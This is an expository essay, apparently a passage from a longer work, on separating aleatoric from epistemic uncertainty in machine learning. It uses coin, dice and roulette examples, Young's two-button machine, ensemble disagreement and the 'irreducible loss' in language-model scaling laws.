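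Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) use a coin flip to explain aleatoric uncertainty in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, a study of how a language model's uncertainty changes as it works through a problem. They call the flip's randomness "intrinsic to the task" and write that even someone certain that the coin is fair could not predict the next flip, and that seeing more flips would not help. This is true if the forecaster has only earlier flips to work from, but false if the forecaster may also measure the launch. The paper's experiments don't depend on the example.

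Roulette is a riskier example of irreducible uncertainty. The doctoral thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) uses it, saying that players cannot know the result of a spin in advance but can know how often each number comes up. Small and Tse's 722 spins are evidence that a player who times the ball can predict the result better than those frequencies allow, so the example works only for bets placed before the ball is launched.

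Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali write in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) that a die roll is deterministic given enough microscopic information, and aleatoric only relative to models that leave that information out. They contrast this with radioactive decay, which standard quantum mechanics treats as random by physical law, so that no richer model would make it deterministic. They warn that "aleatoric" covers both cases. If Bohm's deterministic version of quantum mechanics is right, the decay is determined but no easier to forecast.

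Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* that uncertainty about a coin toss becomes epistemic once someone can learn the coin's physical state, so the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the available apparatus. They apply this to ambiguous questions people ask language models. An earlier method, by Hou and colleagues, classed the resulting uncertainty as aleatoric, or irreducible, because it came from the data, but also proposed asking users what they meant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that this is contradictory, because a follow-up question can remove the uncertainty.

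*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) states that more training observations cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which is "therefore often considered irreducible". A footnote gives the example of a model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and area have different outcomes, but adding the location explains much of the difference. Uncertainty that is irreducible in this sense may therefore still be reduced by means other than collecting more observations.

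### Young's two-region example

Even the narrower test of whether more data of the same kind would help does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Young proves this with a small example, which we can picture as a machine with two buttons. The machine contains a hidden bit, *J*, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes. Button A shows the result of a fair coin flip, whatever *J* is. Button B always shows *J*. All the training examples come from button A, and the model has to predict what button B will show.

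Pressing A a million times gives no information about *J*, because A's results have the same probabilities whether *J* is 0 or 1. The model's uncertainty about B therefore stays at exactly one bit, which a single press of B would remove.

Researchers usually measure the two kinds of uncertainty with the formula

*H*(*Y* | *D*) = *H*(*Y* | *J*, *D*) + *I*(*J*; *Y* | *D*)

where *D* is the training data. *H*(*Y* | *J*, *D*) is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who also knew *J*, and they call it aleatoric. *I*(*J*; *Y* | *D*) is what that person would gain by knowing *J*, and they call it epistemic. For button B, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is one bit. But if epistemic uncertainty is whatever disappears with more training data, none of this bit is epistemic, so it would have to be aleatoric. The formula and the definition therefore contradict each other, and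 nobody can consistently accept both.

Young also considers a noisier machine, in which B shows *J* only 90 per cent of the time and the opposite bit otherwise. The uncertainty about B is still one bit, but now 0.47 bits of it are aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic. Pressing A changes neither part, but pressing B ten times reduces the epistemic part to less than 0.01 bits.

The problem remains even if a few training examples come from B. Suppose B always shows *J*, and one example in a million comes from B. After 100,000 examples, the model would still have 0.90 bits of uncertainty on average, because it would probably not have seen B. In general, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the share that comes from B.

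Young therefore replaces the two categories with three.

| Kind of uncertainty | What removes it | Example with dice |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing within the chosen description | Which face comes up, for someone who records only results |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More examples from the same source | How often Wolf's die shows a six when Wolf throws it |
| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Examples from a different source | How often a block lands on a given face on a surface nobody has tried |

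The wooden block that Riemer and colleagues tested is a good example of mechanism-reducible uncertainty, because its frequencies differed between throws onto wood and drops onto steel. Someone could throw it onto wood for years without learning its frequencies on steel, while a hundred drops onto steel would give a fair estimate.

Data can also move uncertainty from one category to another. Suppose two fair coins lie under separate cups, and somebody is betting on the right-hand one. Knowing the left-hand coin would not help, so relative to that coin, the bettor's one bit of uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. A truthful observer then says the coins match. The right-hand coin has not changed and the bettor is exactly as unsure as before, but knowing the left-hand coin would now settle the bet, so the whole bit has become epistemic. Young uses an equivalent example to show that an observation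 can create epistemic uncertainty.

Young's results also undermine a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, the disagreement among separately trained networks. Young trained groups of eight networks on a version of the noisy machine. Their disagreement fell from about 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.53 bits. The networks agreed because training led them all to the best available answer, a probability of one half. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that the remaining uncertainty is irreducible.

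Young discusses the objection that few researchers take the definition literally, and that they mean some data could, in principle, reduce epistemic uncertainty. Young replies that they then have to say which data, and that many systems follow the literal definition anyway by responding to high epistemic uncertainty with more examples from the same source. This criticism is fair to those systems but less fair to Kendall and Gal, who noted that more training data does not explain away the uncertainty about images unlike those in the training set.

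### Where a die's launch fits

The unmeasured launch of a die resembles the hidden bit *J*. We can't tell from past results how the die will leave the hand on the next throw, but a good enough measurement of that throw could let us predict which face comes up. Uncertainty about the launch therefore seems to be mechanism-reducible.

However, *J* never changes, so pressing B once is enough to answer every later question about B. Each throw of a die has a new launch, so even a perfect measurement of one throw does not help predict the next. A camera would have to film every roll and forecast the result before the betting closed. Filming adds an input to each example, as location does for houses, whereas pressing B adds an example from a different source. Under Young's formula, variation that is new in every example counts as aleatoric unless *J* includes the launch of the throw to be predicted.

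The die also differs from the machine in how much a measurement reveals. Pressing B shows *J* directly, but a forecast from the launch has to follow the die through its bounces. When objects collide, predicting each further bounce requires several times more precision, so real equipment would leave some uncertainty about many rolls.

### Curves that level off

Researchers often treat a model's remaining error as irreducible when more data stops improving the model. Haußmann and colleagues point out that this can also happen when the chosen kind of model cannot represent the true pattern. Such an error is epistemic, even though infinite data would not remove it. For example, a model that assumes every coin toss has the same probability of heads would settle near one half on the tosses that Bartoš and colleagues recorded, and would then stop improving. It could not use the starting side, which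 is in the same records and helps to predict each toss.

The same caution applies to the "irreducible loss" of language models, which predict the next piece of a text from the preceding text. A scaling law is a curve fitted to a model's average prediction error, or loss, at different sizes of model or training set. "Irreducible loss" is the constant term in the curve's formula, the value that the loss approaches as those sizes grow without limit. The constant is an extrapolation, and the fit alone doesn't show how much of it comes from the text and how much from limitations that all the fitted models share. The fit also doesn't rule out that other information, such as who wrote the text and why, could make the next words easier to predict.

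Young gives a statistical test that can show that more examples of the same kind help, but not that they don't. They help if epistemic uncertainty falls significantly as examples accumulate, but if it stays flat, they may still be helping too slowly for the test to detect. The test also needs a trustworthy estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which disagreement between networks doesn't provide.

### Checks before using the label

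Anyone who calls an outcome irreducible should say which inputs the forecaster has and when the forecast is due. For example, someone who bets before the throw and knows only that the die is fair has 2.585 bits of uncertainty about the result. That figure could change if the bettor had other inputs or could bet later. Calling the roll irreducibly random without stating such conditions is a claim about physics that no data set can support.

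Repeating the process under tighter control can show whether the variation comes from unrecorded conditions. When Diaconis's machine launched a coin identically each time, the coin always landed the same way. If the outcomes vary less under tighter control, some of the supposed noise came from whatever the experimenter held steady, but if they vary as much as before, the cause may still be something the experimenter didn't control.

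The residuals, the differences between the forecasts and the results, may also contain a pattern. It is useful to check whether they vary with the time, the operator, the starting position or the previous result. Jaynes found two likely defects in Wolf's die by looking at which faces came up too often. But a pattern can show up only if someone recorded the relevant details, and Longcor recorded only whether each roll was odd or even. Patternless residuals also don't prove that nothing determines the outcome, since the digits of pi look patternless even though they are fully determined.

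The most direct check is to add a sensor and compare forecasts made with and without it, on cases that neither model saw in training. If both models make good use of their inputs, the improvement in the average score estimates *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*). Smaller effects take more cases to detect. In the illustrative die example, detecting the effect of the starting face at two standard errors would take about 500 rolls. The effect of the late video would be obvious almost at once, since a guesser has only a 1 in 216 chance of naming three faces correctly in a row.

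### Chasing noise and giving up too early

A researcher who never accepts that anything is noise will find patterns that are not there. If someone tests 100 useless measurements against the usual 5 per cent threshold, about five will appear to help. A flexible model with many inputs can also memorise noise in its training examples and then predict new cases worse than a simpler model would. Even a real effect may not be worth pursuing. For example, a board-game player gains nothing by filming the dice.

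Calling an outcome irreducible too early is harder to notice, because nobody sees the forecasts that a better measurement would have allowed. The label can also make the mistake worse, because under Kendall and Gal's formula a network reduces the influence of examples it predicts badly. This is sensible if those examples contain faulty measurements, but if they follow a rare pattern, the network is less likely to learn it. Treating a shared cause as independent noise also understates the uncertainty in totals, such as the sum of 10,000 rolls of a single die that might be biased.

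How long to keep looking should depend on how serious each mistake is. Where mistakes are serious, as in medical diagnosis, a cheap measurement that nobody has tried is worth trying even if it will probably fail. Collecting more examples from the same source is worth less effort once the curve has levelled off, because by Young's analysis they may not help at all.

Within these limits, the label helps people decide what to do next. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with one that could have any bias, all equally probable. The probability of heads on the first toss is one half for both. After one head, it rises to two-thirds for the unknown coin but stays at one half for the fair coin. Someone who will have to bet on one of these coins later therefore benefits from tossing it again first only if its bias is unknown.

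A model that reports epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately can handle each differently. When its uncertainty is mostly epistemic, it can select the most informative examples for labelling. When its uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, more labels of the same kind won't help, so it can withhold its answer and pass the case to a person who may have other information. The two estimates also take different amounts of time. Kendall and Gal's aleatoric estimate added almost nothing to the 150 milliseconds their network took per image, while the epistemic estimate required running the network 50 times and often made it about 50 times slower. A driver-assistance system that has to react within a fraction of a second can't wait that long, so the uncertainty it can't reduce in time is effectively irreducible for that decision.
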